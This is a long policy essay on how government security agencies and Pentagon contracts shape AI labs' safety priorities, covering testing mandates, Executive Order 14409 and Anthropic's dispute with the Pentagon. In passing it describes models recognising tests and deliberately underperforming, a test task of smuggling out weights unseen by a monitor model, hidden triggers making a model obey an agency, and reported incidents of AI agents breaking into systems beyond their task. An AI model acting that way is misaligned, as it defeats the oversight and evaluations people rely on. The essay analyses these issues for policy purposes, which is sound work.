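Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it and had its machines rigged so the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in 2020.

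Crypto AG is the most extreme known case of an intelligence agency weakening a commercial security product, but it is a poor guide to ordinary contracts. The agencies owned the company and could dismiss its managers, and its customers were the governments they wanted to spy on. A frontier lab has its own shareholders, sells mostly to businesses and the public, and can refuse a government request, as Anthropic did. Still, the case shows that most of a company's employees can work for decades without knowing that their product serves an intelligence agency.

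### What an agency would gain from a weak AI safeguard

The NSA is responsible for both protecting communications and intercepting them, and the second job gave it a reason to weaken encryption. Some AI safeguards create a similar conflict. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used program, an agency may want the flaw fixed or may want to exploit it. Refusals that keep criminals from using a model for hacking also keep the military from doing so.

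The history of cryptography gives more reason to expect agencies to interfere with safeguards against misuse than with misalignment research. What an agency would gain from ordinary misalignment is less clear, because a model that ignores its operators is dangerous to spies too. One exception would be a secret trigger that made a model obey an agency over its owner. Agencies may also keep useful findings about misalignment to themselves, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis, or take no interest in the subject.

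### Whether outsiders could find similar damage in AI testing

Cryptographers could examine Dual EC because NIST had published the whole algorithm. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most leading AI models, and governments keep some of their tests of these models secret. A lack of expertise is less of a problem than it was with DES. According to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, no one outside the NSA could analyse DES when IBM submitted it. Today, many university and non-profit researchers can evaluate AI models if they get access.

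Cryptographers also had a precise standard. A generator's output should be indistinguishable from random bits, so a proof of bias was enough to show that Dual EC failed. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an aligned model, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe.

Cryptographers could show mathematically that a back door was possible, but evidence of what the NSA intended came from Snowden's leak and from internal NIST papers obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests. The NSA has also declassified large parts of its Cold War history at the request of the National Security Archive. The Freedom of Information Act also covers the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs, as The Intercept's lawsuit showed, but not a private company's internal emails or research budgets.

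Six years passed between the public warning about Dual EC and NIST's advice to stop using it, even with a published algorithm, capable critics and a clear standard. An agency that neglected misalignment would be harder to catch, because there would be no faulty algorithm to examine. Outsiders would need to know which tests the agency ran and which it left out.

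## What governments have asked testing bodies and labs to examine

Governments keep many AI test results secret, but they have published most of their testing bodies' instructions. These documents show which dangers officials wanted examined and when the list changed.

Government instructions to testing bodies show less about the labs' priorities than about the testing bodies' own. A mandate binds the testing body, but Anthropic or Google can study misalignment without being asked. Testing bodies can also examine dangers that their founding texts don't mention, and a full team may still be working on a risk that no longer appears in press releases. The instructions matter more to a lab once its release date depends on the tests they prescribe, which began to happen in the United States in 2026.

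### The founding texts of 2023

The American institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave three examples of how a general-purpose model could pose a serious security risk: by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. Companies developing such models had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found.

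A few days later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the first tests. Testers would measure how much a model could help with cybercrime, dangerous biology or chemistry, and disinformation. They would study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy. They would check for weaknesses in a model's protection, including poorly secured weights. They would also look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication. The institute would have no say over whether a company released a model.

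National security was part of the British case for a government institute from the start. The founding paper argued that only governments could test for some dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. So in Britain, the tie to security agencies and the instruction to study loss of control came at the same time.

### Britain replaces "Safety" with "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.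 It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The release didn't mention loss of control, although Kyle promised in it that the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated the list of criminal and military dangers in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, but added that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He didn't mention a request from a security agency, though a minister might not have disclosed one.

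The AI Security Institute's own plans are more detailed. *Our Research Agenda*, first issued in May 2025, covers six kinds of risk, including autonomous systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight. The institute's researchers want to know whether models could get around the controls on them and whether the models are inclined to try. They map possible failures using methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through its possible causes.

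The institute also built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The same task could serve security agencies as a test of insider theft and misalignment researchers as a test of loss of control.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government defined loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a junior minister, gave no definition but confirmed that the AI Security Institute was studying models' ability to evade human control and their tendency towards misaligned actions, and was helping to fund outside alignment research. In April the institute published an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

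Britain therefore shows that a testing body can form closer security ties without dropping misalignment from its agenda. UK AISI gained defence and police partners and put "Security" in its name, but it continued to study misalignment. This may be partly because it had enough money to study several dangers at once. Its mandate also included loss of control from the start, and staff hired to study the problem were there to defend that work when the name changed.

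### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

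In June 2025, it was hard to call loss of control a demonstrable risk because most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents a year later involved real systems and victims. CAISI could now study such behaviour without any change to its instructions, especially since the words "such as" show that their list of risks is not exhaustive.

In the statement, the department also told CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior". CAISI therefore had a specific instruction to look for a hidden trigger in a Chinese model, but none to look for deception that ordinary training had caused in an American one. The earlier suggestion that security agencies might look for an enemy and overlook a fault was only an inference from their purpose. This written mandate contains the same distinction, although it came from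 a civilian department.

By contrast, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DARPA work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. CAISI therefore had a reason to study some of the methods that misalignment researchers use.

### The testing agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for publishing anything about the tests and didn't include other frontier labs.

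On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen.

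Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, in classified settings if necessary. Testing these versions shows how much help a determined criminal could get from the underlying model. It reveals less about whether the finished model would deceive an ordinary user, because the training that makes a model refuse requests may also change its other behavior. The agreements also allow testing after release and joint research, which could fill this gap, but NIST didn't specify the topics.

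The table shows whether each text names a risk. The last row covers Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Date | Text | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Weight theft | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | Founding paper (UK government) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
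| 14 February 2025 | Press release on the new name (UK government) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 24 February 2025 | Statement to Parliament (Kyle) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| May 2025 | Research agenda (AI Security Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June 2025 | Creation of CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce) | Yes | Yes | No | Only in adversaries' systems |
| May 2026 | Lab agreements (NIST) | No | No | No | No |
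| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) | Yes | No | In general terms | No |

Britain had not given up on loss of control, although the press release of 14 February 2025, read alone, suggested that it had. The American rows could mislead in the same way. NIST's May 2026 announcement refers only to national security risks in general and names none of the four, but that does not mean CAISI had stopped testing for cyberattacks.

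Still, the American texts moved from AI safety towards AI security over two and a half years, and the Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift. The Pentagon's awards to four labs can't have caused it, because they came in July 2025, after Trump had revoked the Biden order and Lutnick had announced CAISI. The change of government is a simpler explanation. Lutnick presented the new centre as a break with his predecessors' regulation, and the public texts contain no sign that a security agency asked for the new list.

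### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order of 2 June 2026 followed alarm over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. The final order allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said labs could now comply without delaying their releases.

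The process starts with a test that does not require a lab's agreement. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. It also told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. NIST, which includes CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director does not have to consult it on the decision.

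A lab that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is still developing would count as covered. If it would, the lab can give the government access under rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. This access can last up to 30 days and ends when the lab plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may have to wait longer.

The lab and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let defenders of critical infrastructure use a powerful model before attackers can. A bank, for example, could use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

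The order rules out using this section to require a licence or permit for releasing an AI model. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, which is based on a classified test they can neither see nor contest.

### What a threshold based on hacking leaves out

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could teach someone to make a nerve agent, or that regularly deceived its operators, would fall below it if it were bad at hacking. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the focus on hacking understandable. But one of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the threshold to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to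 speed up AI research by itself. Otherwise, he warned, the government might not see other dangers until they materialised.

The rest of the order is also mostly about cyber defence. It creates a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and it directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording implies a person with a criminal purpose, so it fits poorly with an agent like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal later that month while working on health research. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order, calls for controllable AI, but only in systems that national security agencies adopt.

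The narrow threshold does less harm than it may appear to, because it determines which models officials see early, and the order doesn't limit what they may examine once they have access. CAISI can also test for other dangers under its separate agreements. Hacking skill is a sensible warning sign for loss of control, because a model would probably need it to break out of a lab's network. UK AISI planned for its cyber and autonomous systems teams to jointly test whether models could attack a developer's own computers and take the weights.

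But measuring a model's skill doesn't show whether the model is inclined to use it. Even if the benchmark is classified so that labs can't train their models on the questions, a misaligned model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Officials would need a way to detect this before they could trust a low score, so even a threshold based only on cyber skill depends on misalignment research.

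Security agencies may also want early access to models that are good at hacking for reasons unrelated to safety. The Congressional Research Service expects them to use the review period to explore offensive as well as defensive uses. The NSA could gain from both, as with encryption, which gives it a reason to test for cyber capabilities that it doesn't have for misalignment. Its interest in cyber testing is therefore likely to last whether or not the tests make anyone safer.

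### The unpublished framework

The White House had until August to design the voluntary framework for the labs. It met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which officials still declined to publish. They presented the text to companies on 4 August and didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory.

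Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing these people, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. In principle, "national security risks" could include biological weapons or loss of control, which would make the phrase broader than the order's cyber threshold. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a follow-up from September, cites one source as saying that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one.

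The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs fear being left out because customers might prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to their public release rather than early versions. Such models are suitable for judging what a criminal could do with the product. But misalignment that arose during training is hard to correct a few weeks before launch, and the lab may have been using the model internally for months. The hacks by OpenAI's agents involved an unreleased model. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the NSA to test internal models too,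 including those a company never intends to release.

The other detail is that models would stay in highly secure environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, a rule against theft and insider threats would also restrict what an unreleased model could do inside the lab for up to 30 days. That would limit the damage a misaligned model could cause, even if nobody wrote the rule for that purpose. It could also keep the lab's alignment researchers from studying the model just before release.

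The framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. Such reports would help misalignment researchers in particular, because a model that behaves well in tests may show signs of misalignment only in real use. The European Union already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the American framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

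### One agency as author and judge of the test

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check by people who have the technical knowledge to catch a mistake. Liu also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners, without which nobody can judge whether officials chose them properly.

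Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would still make the final decisions.

This would improve on the arrangement behind Dual EC, in which NIST accepted the NSA's mathematics without enough specialists to check it. But the centres Liu names work largely for the Defense Department. They could discover that the NSA had measured hacking skill badly, but they would have little reason to ask why the benchmark measured nothing else. Independent evaluators with access to the models, which Bearman suggests, might ask that question. He also argues that government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models.

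### Whether the labs can say no

The cyber threshold's effect on a lab's priorities depends largely on whether companies can ignore it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they can't. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by 8 July.

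The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank critical of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government also imposed the export controls under separate powers, so they don't prove that a lab would suffer for declining the voluntary review. But executives could see that the government was able to keep a model off the market, and that Mythos's hacking ability had drawn the government's attention.

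A lab that expects the same kind of delay has an obvious reason to move staff onto cyber safeguards before a launch. No comparable government procedure delays a model because it did badly on a test for deception. Delaying releases over cyber concerns is the closest thing in the official record to a way a security agency could change a lab's priorities. Because it works through release dates, it would affect a lab with no defence contract as much as one with several.

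### CAISI's lost directors and missing reports

While the NSA gained a central role, CAISI, the civilian testing centre, lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations. Collin Burns was director for four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations.

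By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The new name does not indicate which risks the centre should study.

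The change in supervision may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

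Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $10 million in less than an hour and a half.

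CAISSI has so little money that testing for one danger means neglecting another much sooner than it would in Britain. Extra funding could therefore help misalignment testing even if most of it went to cyber work. But one of the centre's two White House supervisors works only on cybersecurity, which gives it a reason to produce results in his field if it wants his support. Outsiders can't tell whether it has favoured his field, because it no longer publishes its evaluations.

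Some members of Congress want to settle the centre's position by law. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, also wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. She argues its work should be open to question and "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

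## What the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs ask for

The Intercept obtained contract papers covering the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as well as later amendments. These papers are the best public record of what the military asked the labs to do, but the government blacked out much of the text. They also include only one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's.

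### The clauses of the 2025 contracts

Each company agreed to build prototypes that would give the military an advantage or help it make decisions, in areas from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Much of the readable text concerns what the two sides would tell each other. The Pentagon could share test data based on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. The labs would report on how well their models performed and how they expected the technology to develop.

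| Clause | What it provides | Danger it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | The Pentagon briefs labs on missions and threats | Mainly misuse and espionage, though "threats" is undefined |
| Briefings by Google | Google tells the Pentagon how adversaries use AI | Misuse and espionage |
| Risk forecasting | Labs predict the dangers of their next models | Any, including misalignment |
| Refinement of models | Labs adapt models for fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | None directly |
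| Embedded engineers (OpenAI, February 2026) | Company staff help military units use the system | None directly |
| "System Oversight" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Entirely blacked out | Unknown |
| Deliverables added by amendment | Descriptions blacked out | Unknown |

The risk forecasting clause is the one that could most easily cover misalignment. Its stated purpose is to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise" from new models and reduce their risks. A lab that expected its next model to be better at deceiving its operators could report that under this clause. But the clause covers predictions and exercises, and the published wording doesn't require experiments on deception. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suited the companies. If she is right, a lab could satisfy the clause by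 discussing loss of control without doing any more research on it.

The Pentagon has a more direct influence on products. The threat briefings are meant to inform what the labs develop and release, and the Pentagon hoped, as a customer normally would, that the exchange would lead to models better suited to its work. This affects safety research only if the same people work on both products and safety, or if managers begin to rank dangers by how often they come up in briefings.

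OpenAI's embedded engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. There they could see how models fail in real use, which misalignment researchers outside the military rarely get to see. OpenAI also says that its safety and alignment researchers will help improve the systems over time. This is the clearest sign in the published terms that alignment staff will work for a security customer, but it doesn't show whether they will study misalignment or make the product easier to use.

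The "System Oversight" section might cover monitoring of the model, of the officers who use it, or only who may audit the contract. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section. This is weak evidence about those companies, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements when The Intercept published its report.

### A request for models that rarely refuse

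One amendment in the released papers lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government deny ever agreeing to this. According to Biddle, an OpenAI spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract left it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appeared in no active contract with the company.

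The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final text. Neither side gave The Intercept the version they say is correct. OpenAI's 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

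Accounts of the final contract differ, but OpenAI's confirms that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. It also implies that a lab could reject that request and still win the larger classified deal a few weeks later, so the episode is weak evidence that the Pentagon got what it asked for.

A government user can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A disease specialist's questions about a pathogen can look like a terrorist's, and a model that can't tell who is asking may refuse both. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

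Making a model refuse less affects both misuse and misalignment research, though it belongs to neither. It is not misuse research because the officer using the model is authorised, and it is not misalignment research because a refusal the lab trained into the model is intended. Suppose a model refuses 40 of every 1,000 requests from a military office, and 30 of those refusals are mistakes. Fixing every mistake would bring the refusal rate down to 1% and would be useful work for misuse staff, who have to teach the model to recognise legitimate requests. But if the contract rewards the lowest possible rate, the lab also has a reason to remove the ten refusals it intended.

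A model that rarely refuses is also more valuable to a thief, so its weights need better protection. The main difficulty for misalignment researchers is that the lab now has two versions to study. If engineers retrained the model to make the military version, they may have changed other behaviour too, and test results from the public version may not apply to it. If they only adjusted a filter outside the model, more of the earlier results should hold. In September 2026 Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, so the problem is already practical, although it is unclear from that description whether the tuning reduced refusals.

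### Two limits on the use of Claude

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon was mainly about written commitments, and model refusals were a side issue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of the break. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations, so the military could use Claude for hacking that would count as misuse by a criminal. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

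In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

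Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

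Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. But on the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here". The Intercept reports that the Pentagon soon reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to use their models on classified networks.

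The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military officers should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. OpenAI says it was clear from its own negotiations that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. From that point of view, Anthropic wanted control over military decisions to prevent something the military did not intend to do.

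Anthropic argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI would make possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not enforce its limits by technical means because, once it had handed over a model, it could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down.

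### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The company won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled in August 2026. The law at issue there defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government was left with its distrust of the company, which it based largely on Anthropic's public criticism.

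The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was already using it, according to news reports. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic so broadly.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon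 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Later that month, Vincent reported that 17 former officials from both parties had backed Anthropic and warned that the decision would threaten all defence contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case. Anthropic therefore began December still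 excluded under one law, though it had won under the other.

### Unreliable, unpredictable or misaligned

Although the quarrel was over permitted uses, both sides made arguments about unreliable models that come close to misalignment.

A weapon can be unreliable without being misaligned. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier because its camera is poor, its goal is right and a better camera would help. But if engineers trained the drone with a reward for every confirmed hit, and it learned to select targets whose destruction is easy to confirm, it is misaligned. A better camera would then only help it find more of the wrong targets.

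Amodei's argument about weapons could cover both cases. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that a mistake in this setting could have grave consequences. His argument about surveillance is closer to a concern about misalignment. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. There, an agent would exceed its task without an attacker or malicious user, much as OpenAI's agent did a few months later in the Medicare break-in.

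Michael's memorandum also raised real problems with AI models, but blamed them on the supplier. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black box "controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or back doors, and that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it. However, a model can be misaligned from the first day, without any drift. Michael was right that a buyer might not notice a hidden bias, but a buyer who switched to another lab would face the same problem.

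Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. The judge noted that the government had not explained why such tests would miss hidden biases. Anthropic's answer also had a weakness, which a misalignment researcher could have raised: models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Neither the Pentagon's memorandum nor the judge's account of it includes that argument, which suggests that officials were thinking about sabotage rather than problems that training might have introduced.

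When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had overreached. In its petition, Anthropic complains that the majority's rule applies even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. If Anthropic reads the rule correctly, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier just because its model is unpredictable, and labs would have a commercial reason to make their models more predictable.

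So far, though, the Pentagon has used this power against Anthropic, which warned it about the limits of the lab's own model. Hegseth criticized the company by remarking that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Another lab's executives could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to tell a military customer what their model does badly. That would hurt misalignment research even if its budget stayed the same, because its most useful findings are often unwelcome.

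### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

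The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Breaking Defense interprets it as aimed at Anthropic, with an exception that lets the NSA keep using Mythos. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing or operations that need a particular system. The memorandum doesn't mention usage policies by name, so its effect on them depends largely on what officials count as a pattern of conduct.

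Taken literally, the rule in NSPM-11 restricts technical safeguards more than promises in a contract. Anthropic's limits were only promises. Claude Gov's monitor gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests), which it can update. It presents this as a stronger guarantee than Anthropic's. But a safeguard that can stop a forbidden use is a capability to prevent use, so NSPM-11 may allow it only if the government knows about it and approves.

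This matters for misalignment because the logs used to detect an officer's forbidden request can also be used to detect a model doing something nobody asked for. If a lab can't see the logs, it can't learn from what the model did. Government staff could do the monitoring, and NSPM-11 requires controllable systems, which it defines as those whose operators can watch what they do and correct them. But those staff would need a way to tell the lab's researchers what they had found.

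NSPM-11 also gives the strongest official support for something like alignment research of any Pentagon-related document. It requires agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. But the memorandum sets no budget for this work and ties it to "mission requirements".

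NSPM-11 is more concrete about protecting the labs from espionage than about steerability, which it lists as a general research priority. It gave officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, running joint attack exercises and securing data centres. One stated aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could include tests for misalignment, but the memorandum doesn't require them.

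### What OpenAI agreed to and what it later promised

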